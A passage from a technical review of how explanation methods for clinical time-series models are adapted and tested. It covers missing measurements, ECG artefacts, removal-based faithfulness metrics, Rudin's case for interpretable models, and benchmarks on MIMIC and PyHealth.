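| Effect of the order: total minus value | 0.8 | 0 |

The last row is the missingness term. A model with missingness indicators can provide it as a separate attribution for the indicator, but models that take events as input have no such indicator. The two baselines that Yeo and colleagues tried for Integrated Gradients correspond roughly to the first two rows. A vector of zeros represents a deleted test, and a typical value represents a normal result. The zeros only approximate the absence of an event, because an unmeasured value has no vector in a model that takes events as input. Yeo and colleagues used the typical value in their comparison, so those scores largely leave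 out the effect of ordering the test.

Even in I-STraTS, where w · e(variable) is the same whatever the result is, the split depends on choosing a reference value such as 4.2. This is because training could move a constant from e(variable) to e(value) without changing any prediction.

The distinction matters most when a hospital changes its routines. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who must start ticking a box for every routine check. A recorded check is then no longer a sign of concern, and a model that relied on it becomes less accurate. Using a model can also make the signal it relies on less reliable, if doctors order tests in response to its alerts. An explanation with a missingness term would show which predictions such changes could affect.

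### Adapting post-hoc methods to events

FIT, WinIT and Dynamask require a value for every variable at every time step, so Yeo and colleagues had to rebuild them for models that take sparse events as input.

FIT and WinIT use a network to generate replacement readings. Dropping that network and deleting events instead gave the best results, better than giving the network information about which values were missing. To score a variable at time t, the adapted FIT keeps that variable's event and deletes the others at that time. The adapted WinIT deletes a variable's events within a window. These changes alter what the scores mean. The original methods compare a potassium of 5.8 with other plausible results, while the adapted ones compare it with a record in which nobody ordered the test, so the score now includes the effect of the order.

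Dynamask needs to change its input gradually, but an event is either in the record or not. Yeo and colleagues therefore multiplied each event's vector by its mask value or blended it with a replacement event's vector. With blending, a mask value of 0.5 gives a vector halfway between two events, which no real record could produce. The final test avoids this by keeping or replacing each event completely. TimeX and TimeX++ did little better than chance even after adaptation, so Yeo and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

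They also deleted every score that fell on an unmeasured cell, so none of the methods could mark a missing test as important. Without this step, Dynamask and TimeSHAP would have ranked some empty cells near the top, even though altering those cells has no effect. The low removal scores of FIT, WinIT and Dynamask in that comparison may therefore partly reflect the adaptations, and these methods might do better on continuous waveforms.

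### Artefacts and signal quality

A measurement can also be present but wrong. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* names baseline wander, electrode movement and electrical activity in other muscles as the three main sources of interference in ECGs recorded while people move about. Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace, at 0.05 to 1 cycle per second, often caused by breathing. The trace can also change abruptly when somebody switches to a different lead, which records the heart's electrical activity from another angle.

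How noise affects a segment model depends on how the model pools segment scores. Suppose a movement gives one of 16 segments an evidence score of 3.0 and the others score 0. The average is 0.19, but a model that takes the highest score predicts from 3.0. Pooling methods that keep a brief event from being averaged away therefore also preserve brief artefacts. A change of lead may make every later segment look abnormal. Baseline wander shifts all segments a little. Subtracting each segment's own average removes the drift, but it would also make the invented patient's steady pressure of 56 look the same as his earlier 72.

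Post-hoc methods should highlight an artefact if the model relied on it. A doctor who sees that an alarm depends on ten seconds of movement can then dismiss it. Laboratory values are harder to check by eye. Blood cells that break in the sample tube release potassium, so the potassium of 5.8 at hour 2 could be falsely high, and carrying it forward would keep the error in the table for 18 hours.

Many studies avoid the problem by excluding poor recordings. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*, confirmed 334 strokes in one hospital's patients and 325 in another's, but only 176 and 154 of these had pulse recordings of adequate quality from the right period. In the second hospital, 9.7% of the patients they kept had a record of atrial fibrillation, compared with 18.1% of those they excluded. An irregular pulse may be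 easy to mistake for a bad signal, so excluding poor recordings can remove patients whose disease makes their pulse irregular.

*From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* notes that most studies of arrhythmia detection report accuracy only on clean data. Studies that add noise usually measure its effect on predictions. For example, *A multitask Transformer-VAE framework for robust PPG denoising and atrial fibrillation screening* simulated poor sensor contact in pulse recordings. With noise almost two-thirds as strong as the signal, its model had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.732 for a plain convolutional network. A model's explanation can change even when its prediction stays the same, because the model may reach the same answer from different parts of the recording.

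Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, added random noise with a tenth of the signal's power to ECGs of single heartbeats. They explained the model's predictions with Grad-CAM, which highlights regions by combining a convolutional network's internal signals with their gradients. The share of Grad-CAM's attribution on the QRS complex, the tall spike of each beat, fell only from 61.4% to 58.9%. This is reassuring about mild noise, but the share is an average, so it can stay steady while the maps for individual beats change. A loose electrode also disturbs the signal much more than this noise does.

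In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) compared eight post-hoc methods on images of heartbeats from people with epilepsy. They altered each image slightly and measured how similar the explanations were before and after, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network, had a median similarity of 0.010 or less, so its explanations before and after a tiny change were practically unrelated. Grad-CAM's explanations hardly changed, which Hutchinson and colleagues attribute to how the method is built. Fatima and colleagues' steady result may therefore reflect Grad-CAM's coarseness more than the reliability of their network.

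Hutchinson and colleagues also trained the same network on two versions of the images, a plain trace and one with colour under the part of the beat that shows the heart recovering. Colour made all eight explanation methods more stable, by up to 0.185, and raised the network's AUROC from 0.719 to 0.903. The stability of an explanation therefore depends on how the data are presented to the model as well as on the explanation method. However, the colours came from the same clinical rule as the risk labels, so the coloured images already showed much of what the network had to predict. The stability results from the first visit also come from 125 heartbeats in only 17 people.

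## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers can't look up which measurements a network relied on, so they test explanations indirectly. Most use removal tests. Others check whether the importance scores sum to the expected total, compare them with signals planted in artificial data, or repeat the explanation after a small change to the input. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another, and some test scores rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

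### Measuring the effect of removal

Let f(x) be the probability that a model gives to the outcome it predicts for recording x. An explanation ranks the inputs, and the test removes the highest-ranked q per cent. Comprehensiveness is the resulting drop:

comprehensiveness(q) = f(x) − f(x without its top q%).

Sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain:

sufficiency(q) = f(x) − f(the top q% of x alone).

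A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the inputs the explanation marks, and low sufficiency, because those inputs alone are nearly enough to produce it.

Suppose a model gives the invented patient a probability of circulatory failure of 0.80. It falls to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35 as the test removes the top 10, 20 and 30 per cent of his data, so the drops are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average of K such drops:

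AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)],

where xₖ is the recording after removal k. Here it is 0.383. Removing data at random would also lower the prediction somewhat, and AOPCR subtracts that effect:

AOPCR = AOPC in the explanation's order − AOPC in random order.

If random removal gives an average drop of 0.10, the AOPCR is 0.283. A negative value means that the ranking did worse than chance.

Conventions differ between papers. Rehman and Mondal count the untouched recording as an extra step with a drop of zero, which would turn 0.383 into 0.288. They also measure drops in the logit, the raw class score before conversion to a probability. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, rank methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). A comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.10 give a score of 0.27. Doubling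 the sufficiency lowers the score only to 0.24, while halving the comprehensiveness lowers it to 0.135.

An average can also obscure how the drop changes as more events are replaced. When Yeo and colleagues tested a transformer that predicts death in MIMIC-III, the drop for their method, TI-SAE, grew to 0.200 with 30% of events replaced, then shrank to 0.146 with 50%. Some of the events replaced after the first 30% may have been making the predictions worse. For Integrated Gradients, the drop kept growing, reaching 0.110 at 50%. TI-SAE's drop was twice as large as that of Integrated Gradients at 20%, but only about a third larger at 50%.

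Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other, as the results for the top 10% of events in the same experiment show.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.082 | −0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Attention weights | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| Random choice | 0.000 | 0.056 |

Integrated Gradients clearly beat random selection on comprehensiveness, but the tenth of events it ranked highest reproduced the prediction much worse than a random tenth did. A random tenth is a representative sample of the stay, and may be nearly enough to reproduce the prediction because many readings are similar. The top-ranked tenth may contain mostly extreme values without the normal ones that balance them.

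### Sums, planted signals and small changes

Local accuracy concerns explanations that add up. It requires

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

where φᵢ is the attribution of input i and φ₀ is a starting value, such as the prediction for the baseline input. The usual error measure is the average of [f(x) − (φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ)]² over many patients. Li and colleagues used a version without φ₀ for SEHM, their surgical model.

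Local accuracy requires only that the segment scores add up to the total change in the model's output. At 04:00 the hypothetical patient's segment scores raised his log-odds by 2.1, from −3.0 to −0.9, and nearly all of the rise came from the hour after 03:00. A chart that assigned the whole 2.1 to the quiet half hour at 20:00 would still have perfect local accuracy.

NDCG@n, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, compares a ranking with known locations. If n time steps carry a planted signal, and rₚ is 1 when the step ranked p-th is one of them and 0 otherwise, then

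DCG@n = r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + … + rₙ/log₂(n + 1),

and NDCG@n is this sum divided by its largest possible value. A correct step counts 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. With four planted steps, a ranking that has correct steps in first, second and fourth place scores 2.06/2.56 = 0.80.

Stability compares the explanation A(x) with the explanations of similar recordings x′:

instability = the largest value of ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

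Jaccard similarity is easier to interpret for explanations that select items from a list. It is the number of items that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. When Yeo and colleagues dropped 5% of events, TI-SAE's selections had a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the clinical model, compared with about 0.01 for random selections. When they instead retrained only the part that chooses concepts for each patient, the similarity was 0.71, so about 53 of the 64 top concepts stayed the same.

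An unstable explanation can still be faithful. If a small change in heart rate sharply changes the model's prediction, a faithful explanation should change too.

### When the altered recording is unlike any real one

Removal tests assume that a drop in the prediction reflects lost information. The main problem is that the output may instead change because the input is unfamiliar. A network cannot process a gap in the data, so the test has to fill the gap with other values, and the result may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

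Take the fall in the patient's pressure, from 72 mmHg at 05:46 to 56 at 05:54. Suppose an explanation marks the seven readings in between and the test removes them:

- With zeros, the patient appears to have no blood pressure for seven minutes. The network has probably never seen a survivor with such a record.
- With the last value carried forward, the pressure stays at 72 and then drops by 16 mmHg in one minute, which looks more like a fault in the line.
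- With a straight line between 72 and 56, the test restores exactly the readings it removed, because the pressure fell by 2 mmHg a minute. The prediction does not change, and the fall appears not to matter.

None of these produces a patient whose pressure never fell, since the pressure is still 56 afterwards. Subtracting the result for random removal, as AOPCR does, corrects the problem only if random removal is equally strange, and scattered gaps are often much less strange than one long gap in the middle of a crisis.

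### Deletion, a typical value or the nearest measurement

Clinical events leave more choice, because a test can delete an event altogether. Yeo and colleagues compared deletion with two kinds of replacement. For the earlier example of a patient with a potassium of 5.8 mmol/l at hour 2 and 3.4 at hour 20, removing the first test has these effects:

| Rule | Potassium at hour 2 after removal | What the drop measures |
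|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No event | The result and the fact that somebody ordered the test |
| Training median (here 4.2) | 4.2 | The difference from a typical patient |
| Patient's nearest measurement | 3.4 | The difference from the patient's other result |

Yeo and colleagues prefer to replace a removed value with the nearest measurement in time because the result most resembles a realistic patient's record. But in this example, that replaces a high potassium with a low one from 18 hours later. When heart rate is charted every hour, the nearest value is usually almost the same as the one removed, so the test barely changes the record. This makes frequently measured variables look less important than they may be.

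The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of methods. These are average removal scores over three tasks and two datasets. STraTS is the model that takes measurements as triplets of time, variable and value.

| Explanation and model | Deletion | Training median | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, transformer | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients, transformer | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
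| Random choice, transformer | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Dynamask, STraTS | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients, STraTS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| Random choice, STraTS | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

With deletion, attention weights score much higher than Integrated Gradients on the transformer, but with either replacement they score lower. Dynamask's results change the most. Its score on STraTS with deletion is the highest of any method on any model, but it falls to about a seventh of that with the nearest measurement as the replacement. Dynamask adjusts a mask for each patient separately, and with deletion it may have found combinations of missing events that disrupt STraTS's predictions. Its high score would then reflect weaknesses in STraTS more than the evidence behind the network's original prediction.

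Retraining tests an explanation by removing the top-ranked inputs from every recording, training a new network on the altered data, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on data with gaps, its accuracy does not fall merely because the gaps are unfamiliar. But it can also learn from evidence that the original network did not use. If the original used only blood pressure, and heart rate predicts the outcome equally well, the new network will be just as accurate, and a correct explanation will fail the test.

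The new network can also predict the outcome from the position of the gaps if an explanation marks the end of the recording for patients who died and the beginning for those who survived. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Repeating the comparison of Yeo and colleagues at five removal levels, with five models, three tasks and two datasets, would require 150 new networks for each explanation method.

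### Single points and whole segments

Neighbouring readings in a clinical recording are usually similar, a property called autocorrelation. Suppose a model summarises half an hour of pressure readings, one per minute, by their median, and all 30 are 56. Replacing 14 of them with 72 leaves the median at 56. Replacing a fifteenth raises it to 64, and a sixteenth raises it to 72. A test that replaces scattered minutes would show no effect until it had replaced half the segment, even though the prediction depends entirely on that segment.

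Yeo and colleagues measured this effect in real records. When they replaced a random half of each patient's events with the nearest measurement, the transformer's prediction of death in MIMIC-III changed by only 0.005 on average.

Such tests therefore favour explanations made of segments. Removing an unbroken half hour removes all the copies of a piece of evidence together, while removing scattered minutes leaves copies behind. Suppose removing a segment chosen by an explanation lowers the prediction by 0.25, removing a random unbroken segment of the same length lowers it by 0.10, and removing the same number of scattered random minutes lowers it by 0.02. The choice of segment then accounts for 0.15 of the drop. A comparison with scattered minutes alone would give 0.23, because it includes the 0.08 that comes from removing the minutes together.

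A fair comparison with a point-based method would add up that method's scores within the same segments before removing any data, although this discards any finer detail in the point scores. Random segments of matching length should serve as the control. Long segments still have an advantage over short ones if the test counts segments instead of minutes.

### Why AOPCR cannot compare models

Early and colleagues reported AOPCR for MILLET, but Rehman and Mondal found that the score depends heavily on how the network is trained. They trained the same network on the same artificial web traffic data and got an AOPCR of 2.46 with their own shorter training and 12.06 with MILLET's original 1,500 passes through the data. The longer training did not improve the explanations, since NDCG@n fell from 0.681 to 0.643.

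The cause is the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit of a trained classifier leaves its predicted class and the ranking of its inputs unchanged but doubles its AOPCR. Converting the logits to probabilities does not remove this dependence on scale. In the worked curve, doubling the log-odds changes the predictions from 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35 to 0.94, 0.50, 0.31 and 0.22, and the average drop rises from 0.383 to 0.597.

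Rehman and Mondal attribute the difference to the training budget. But their shorter training also used early stopping and label smoothing, which MILLET's original training did not. With their setting and ten classes, label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 88.3% and raises the target for each of the others from 0% to 1.3%. A network reaches these values when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 4.2. A larger gap then raises the loss, whereas without smoothing it would always lower it. Smoothing alone might therefore explain much of the difference, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the number of training passes.

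Their advice is to compare AOPCR only between models trained in the same way. Their own results suggest that even this is too generous:

| Model, all with the shorter training | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|
| FCN encoder | 3.83 | 0.533 |
| ResNet encoder | 2.95 | 0.554 |
| SEA-Net | 2.50 | 0.765 |
| MILLET (InceptionTime encoder) | 2.46 | 0.681 |

The two models with the highest AOPCR are the worst at locating the signal. Each was trained only once and was less accurate, so part of their low NDCG@n may come from the models themselves. Still, the table doesn't show that a higher AOPCR means a better explanation when the networks differ. AOPCR is safer for comparing explanations of one trained network, because the scale of the logits is then the same. Dividing each drop by the original logit, as Rehman and Mondal do in some of their plots, removes simple differences in scale between networks.

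### Sparse explanations

A sparse explanation, such as MILLET's for the cutoff class, can score lower on NDCG@n because it leaves out part of the signal. Early and colleagues note that the same sparsity helps on AOPCR, because removing only a few time points sharply lowers the prediction.

Suppose a planted signal is a flat stretch of eight time steps, and the network recognises it only by its two edges. The predicted probability is 0.80, but falls to 0.60 without one edge and to 0.20 without both. Two explanations rank the time steps differently. The first ranks the two edges highest, followed by six steps outside the stretch. The second ranks all eight steps of the stretch from left to right. A test removes the two, four, six and then eight highest-ranked steps from each explanation.

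| Explanation | Prediction after each removal | AOPC | NDCG@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges first | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Whole stretch | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The first explanation is the faithful one, but its NDCG@8 is lower because the score counts every planted step as important, whether or not the network used it. On artificial data, a low NDCG can therefore mean that the network learned a shortcut and the explanation correctly showed it. A doctor might still find the second chart easier to use, since it shows how long the episode lasted.

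### Artificial benchmarks and later tests on clinical records

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known artificial benchmark for time series. The researchers planted signals at known times and in known variables, combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks to classify the series, then measured what share of the data marked by each explanation method was signal and what share of the signal the method found.

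"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" concludes that saliency methods generally failed to identify the important variables over time, largely because they did not separate the importance of a time step from that of a variable. The paper proposes temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which first scores each time step and then the variables within it.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, hid random parts of the recordings while training the networks, so that gaps at test time would not be new to them. This avoids retraining for every explanation, but it works only for networks trained this way and cannot test one that a hospital already uses. Of the six post-hoc methods they compared, Shapley value sampling and Integrated Gradients performed best. Pandey and colleagues cite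 the study as evidence that post-hoc explanations are sensitive to their settings and vary between datasets.

Two evaluations from 2026 test these conclusions on hospital records. Fan and colleagues trained three models on MIMIC-IV for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They explained the models' predictions for about 1,000 samples per task and counted how often each explanation method's combined score beat that of a random ranking.

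| Method | Beat a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 6 of 6 |

The last method applies only to the models with attention. Integrated Gradients did well here, as it did on artificial data. DeepLIFT did worse than chance only on models with attention, possibly because attention layers compensate for a disturbance in one place by shifting weight elsewhere. These results are counts of wins and do not show the size of each margin.

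Yeo and colleagues' results make TSR look less useful than it did in 2020. TSR beat Integrated Gradients on all five of their clinical models with the nearest-measurement rule, but by at most 0.013. With the training median, the two were practically tied on every model. Four of the five models receive each measurement as a separate event, which may make time and variable easier to separate than in the dense tables of the artificial benchmark.

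### Agreement with organ failure scores

Real records have no planted signal, so Yeo and colleagues used SOFA, a severity score for organ failure, as an imperfect substitute. They marked the measurements that indicated severe organ dysfunction and calculated how well each explanation ranked them above the rest. A random ranking had an AUPRC of 0.19, which suggests that about a fifth of the measurements counted as severe. The result measures plausibility, because SOFA reflects what doctors consider serious and does not depend on the network.

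On STraTS, the most plausible explanations were not the most faithful. WinIT agreed best with SOFA (AUROC 0.621), but its removal score of 0.032 was less than half that of Integrated Gradients (AUROC 0.577). Dynamask had a very high removal score under deletion but agreed with SOFA no better than chance.

An explanation's removal score and its agreement with SOFA can also change separately. Yeo and colleagues applied the transformer trained on MIMIC-III to later patients from the same hospital without retraining it. The removal score of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045, while its agreement with SOFA changed little, from 0.567 to 0.552. Prediction accuracy stayed the same.

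SOFA is also a poor reference for some faithful explanations. It does not include lactate, so a reference based on SOFA alone would treat a lactate of 3.1 as unimportant, even in a model of circulatory failure. It also covers only abnormal findings, but a model may predict survival because the blood pressure and creatinine are normal. An explanation that marks those normal values would be faithful to the model but score lower against SOFA. Yeo and colleagues add that SOFA grades each organ separately and cannot capture the full complexity of clinical reasoning.

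Agreement with SOFA also depends on the task. For TI-SAE on the transformer, it was 0.756 for death in MIMIC-III but averaged only 0.593 over all three tasks and both datasets. Readmission and long stays may depend on factors other than organ failure, such as frailty or having nowhere to discharge the patient. If the network had learned to use these factors, a faithful explanation would agree less with SOFA.

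## Built-in and post-hoc explanations compared on clinical data

Whether a hospital should explain a black box at all depends on principle as well as test scores. In the best-known case against it, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions that deeply affect people's lives call for models that are interpretable from the start.

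### Rudin's argument

Her argument has five premises:

1. Interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, complicated and simple models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it let the team correct the data.
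2. Post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and the user can't tell which.
3. A correct explanation can still leave out too much. Rudin shows an image classifier's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", which highlight nearly the same parts of one picture.
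4. People who make decisions often know things that are not in the database. With a black box, it is hard to judge how much this knowledge should change the risk.
5. Complicated systems invite mistakes. One risk score used by American courts has more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain an error. A separate explanation model is one more thing to debug.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter rule, under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It adds that black boxes would then rarely, if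 ever, be used for such decisions.

Rudin's main examples of interpretable models are short lists of rules and scoring systems that a person can add up by hand. A neural network that pools segment scores is much less transparent, so her premises support it only in part. The maps of the husky and the flute are attention maps, so the third premise also counts against models that display attention weights. The fifth premise also applies to a model that processes 33,600 readings from an operation. The second premise supports segment models most, because when a prediction is an exact sum of segment scores, no second model is needed to imitate it.

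### Replies to Rudin

The second premise is strongest against methods that train another model to imitate the black box. Integrated Gradients instead uses gradients from the black box itself, and its attributions add up to a known difference between two predictions. These attributions leave out most of what the network does, just as a segment score leaves out most of what its encoder does, but an incomplete explanation is not necessarily false. Rudin partly allows for this when she proposes calling many such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

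Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate but argue that they are still useful. They point out that people rely on human experts, even though experts' stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgement, and that scientific models can improve understanding even though they are literally false. They also argue that a doctor who can predict how a changed input would affect the risk has some causal understanding of the system, and cite an experiment in which post-hoc explanations improved this ability. This defence works only if the approximation is good enough for the purpose, since an explanation that highlights the wrong hour would not help a doctor predict how the risk would change.

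Built-in explanations may be approximate too. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out that developers often constrain only one part of a model and leave the rest a black box. Their main example is attention over a recurrent network, the design that produces DeepSOFA's hourly maps. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) likewise quotes the view that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Madsen and colleagues find few successes with either built-in or post-hoc explanations.

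The most serious reply is that a better black box may save lives. Suppose 1,000 patients will develop circulatory failure, and that an interpretable model detects 800 of these cases in advance while a black box detects 830 with the same number of false alarms. Rejecting the black box would mean 30 fewer patients get a warning, and some of them might have survived with it. Rudin's rule would allow the black box here because the interpretable model performs worse. The stricter rule would forbid it unless the hospital could prove that nobody can build a better interpretable model, which failed attempts can't prove, however many there are. How much this matters depends on how large the performance gap usually is.

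### How much accuracy is lost

In clinical studies, interpretable models are usually only slightly less accurate than black boxes. RETAIN matched an ordinary recurrent network in its developers' own test, while the interpretable version of STraTS scored 0.021 lower in AUPRC than the standard version. Du and colleagues describe RETAIN as less accurate than newer attention-based models, so the difference in accuracy can grow as black boxes improve.

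Comparing a model with a copy that lacks only the explanation parts gives cleaner evidence. Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*, did this with 22,944 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 8.9% ended in death. At each hour, their network forecasts the worst score for each of six organ systems over the next 24 hours, using the organ scores that make up SOFA. It also gives each organ a relevance score. The predicted risk of death is

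σ(α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α₆e₆),

where eⱼ is the forecast for organ j, αⱼ is its relevance, and σ is the logistic curve, which converts log-odds into a probability.

The AUROC was 0.923 with the explanation parts and 0.909 without them, and the AUPRC was 0.224 with them and 0.227 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test data included only about 300 deaths, so a small drop in performance could have gone undetected.

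The formula as printed also cannot give any patient a predicted risk below 50%, because the forecasts and relevance scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their products is never negative. The printed formula may be missing a constant. The AUROC would not reveal the error, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, but someone who used the six products to explain a patient's risk would notice it at once.

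Most of this evidence comes from tables of vital signs and laboratory results, the kind of data for which Rudin expects no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For waveforms, MILLET and TimeSliver also lost little or no accuracy in the reported comparisons, but these mainly used general benchmarks.

### The PyHealth benchmark

Fan and colleagues also compared the explanation methods with each other on MIMIC-IV, and the code is part of PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical prediction. The data covered 137,778 patients for predicting death, 220,853 samples for length of stay and 179,945 for diabetic ketoacidosis. The three models were StageNet, a recurrent network; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a Transformer.

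| Model | Death, AUPRC | Death, AUROC | Ketoacidosis, AUPRC | Ketoacidosis, AUROC | Length of stay, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StageNet | 0.687 | 0.958 | 0.079 | 0.860 | 0.586 |
| StageAttn | 0.696 | 0.944 | 0.078 | 0.845 | 0.582 |
| Transformer | 0.613 | 0.949 | 0.108 | 0.840 | 0.243 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that adding attention does not harm prediction. This is roughly right, although AUROC fell by about 0.015 on both tasks measured with it. The Transformer evidently failed to learn to predict length of stay, so its explanations for that task are hard to interpret.

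The comparison used only about 1,000 samples per task because some of the methods were too slow for more. Three tasks and three models give nine cases for comparing methods. Gradient-weighted attention needs attention layers, so it could be tested in only six. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the one in each column on the combined score of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Method | Gradient-weighted attention | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | DeepLIFT | GIM | LIME | Random |
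|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 4/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/6 | – | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| KernelSHAP | 1/6 | 2/9 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | – | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| GIM | 0/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | – | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| LIME | 1/6 | 0/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 6/9 |

GIM, a gradient method designed for the attention layers of language models, showed no advantage here. LIME came last, perhaps partly because it had only 200 altered records per sample to learn from.

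Gradient-weighted attention beat Integrated Gradients in four of six cases, which is weak evidence that it is more faithful. If the two were equally good and the cases independent, it would win at least four about a third of the time. Fan and colleagues attribute its failures to the badly trained Transformer for length of stay, but that model accounts for at most one of its two losses to Integrated Gradients.

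The methods differ much more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which suggests about 41 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, so it would need roughly three hours.

Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for such data, an objection that applies to auditing a whole database but less to bedside use. KernelSHAP takes 300 hours for 137,778 patients, or about eight seconds per patient. On the same hardware, a 30-bed unit could explain every patient's risk in just under four minutes, in time for an update every five minutes.

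### Why the result does not vindicate attention weights

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight in a trained model by its gradient, which measures how much the predicted outcome would change if that weight changed slightly. It then combines the results across the attention layers.

The earlier example with conjunctive pooling shows why this helps. In that model, the gradient for each attention weight equals the evidence of its segment. Multiplying the weight by the gradient therefore gives the segment's exact contribution, which is 0.06 for the quiet half hour from 05:00 and 0.40 for the half hour in which the patient's pressure fell. Ranking the segments by their raw weights, 0.6 and 0.2, would have put the quiet half hour first.

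The method therefore needs a built-in component, but it is post-hoc because a separate procedure computes the explanation after training. The other five methods in the benchmark are also post-hoc. Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, so their results are not evidence for displaying them. In experiments by Yeo and colleagues, raw weights had lower removal scores than Integrated Gradients on most models when nearby measurements replaced the removed ones.

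The benchmark supports designing a model with later explanation in mind, because adding an attention layer to StageNet made a fast explanation method available with little loss of accuracy.

### Predicting resistant bacteria

Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues (2024) used attention designs and post-hoc methods side by side in *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance*, a study of 3,158 intensive care stays at a hospital in Fuenlabrada, Spain. In 605 of these stays, the laboratory found bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. The models used up to 14 daily time steps of data on ventilation, antibiotics, earlier cultures and the other patients in the unit.

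Both attention designs multiply the raw inputs by a table of weights, with one weight for each variable on each day. In one design, a network computes a new table for each patient, while in the other all patients share a single learned table. The weights are applied before any encoding, so each one corresponds to an actual measurement, unlike DeepSOFA's weights, which apply to hidden vectors. But a recurrent network then processes the weighted data, so a weight does not measure how much that measurement contributes to the predicted risk.

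A higher weight for ventilation than for an antibiotic in the shared table also does not show that ventilation mattered more, because halving all of a variable's weights in the table and doubling the network's input weights for that variable would leave every prediction the same.

One of the post-hoc methods was Dynamask, which learns a mask over the recording. The other, time perturbation, adds random noise to one day of every patient's data and measures how much worse the model predicts. The third day scored highest, at 1.00, followed by the second at 0.91, while most days averaged 0.14. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues suggest that the first days matter because many patients develop resistance within 72 hours. Their data preparation also contributes, because they end a patient's record when the laboratory identifies the resistant bacteria, so the model receives only the first days for many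 of these patients.

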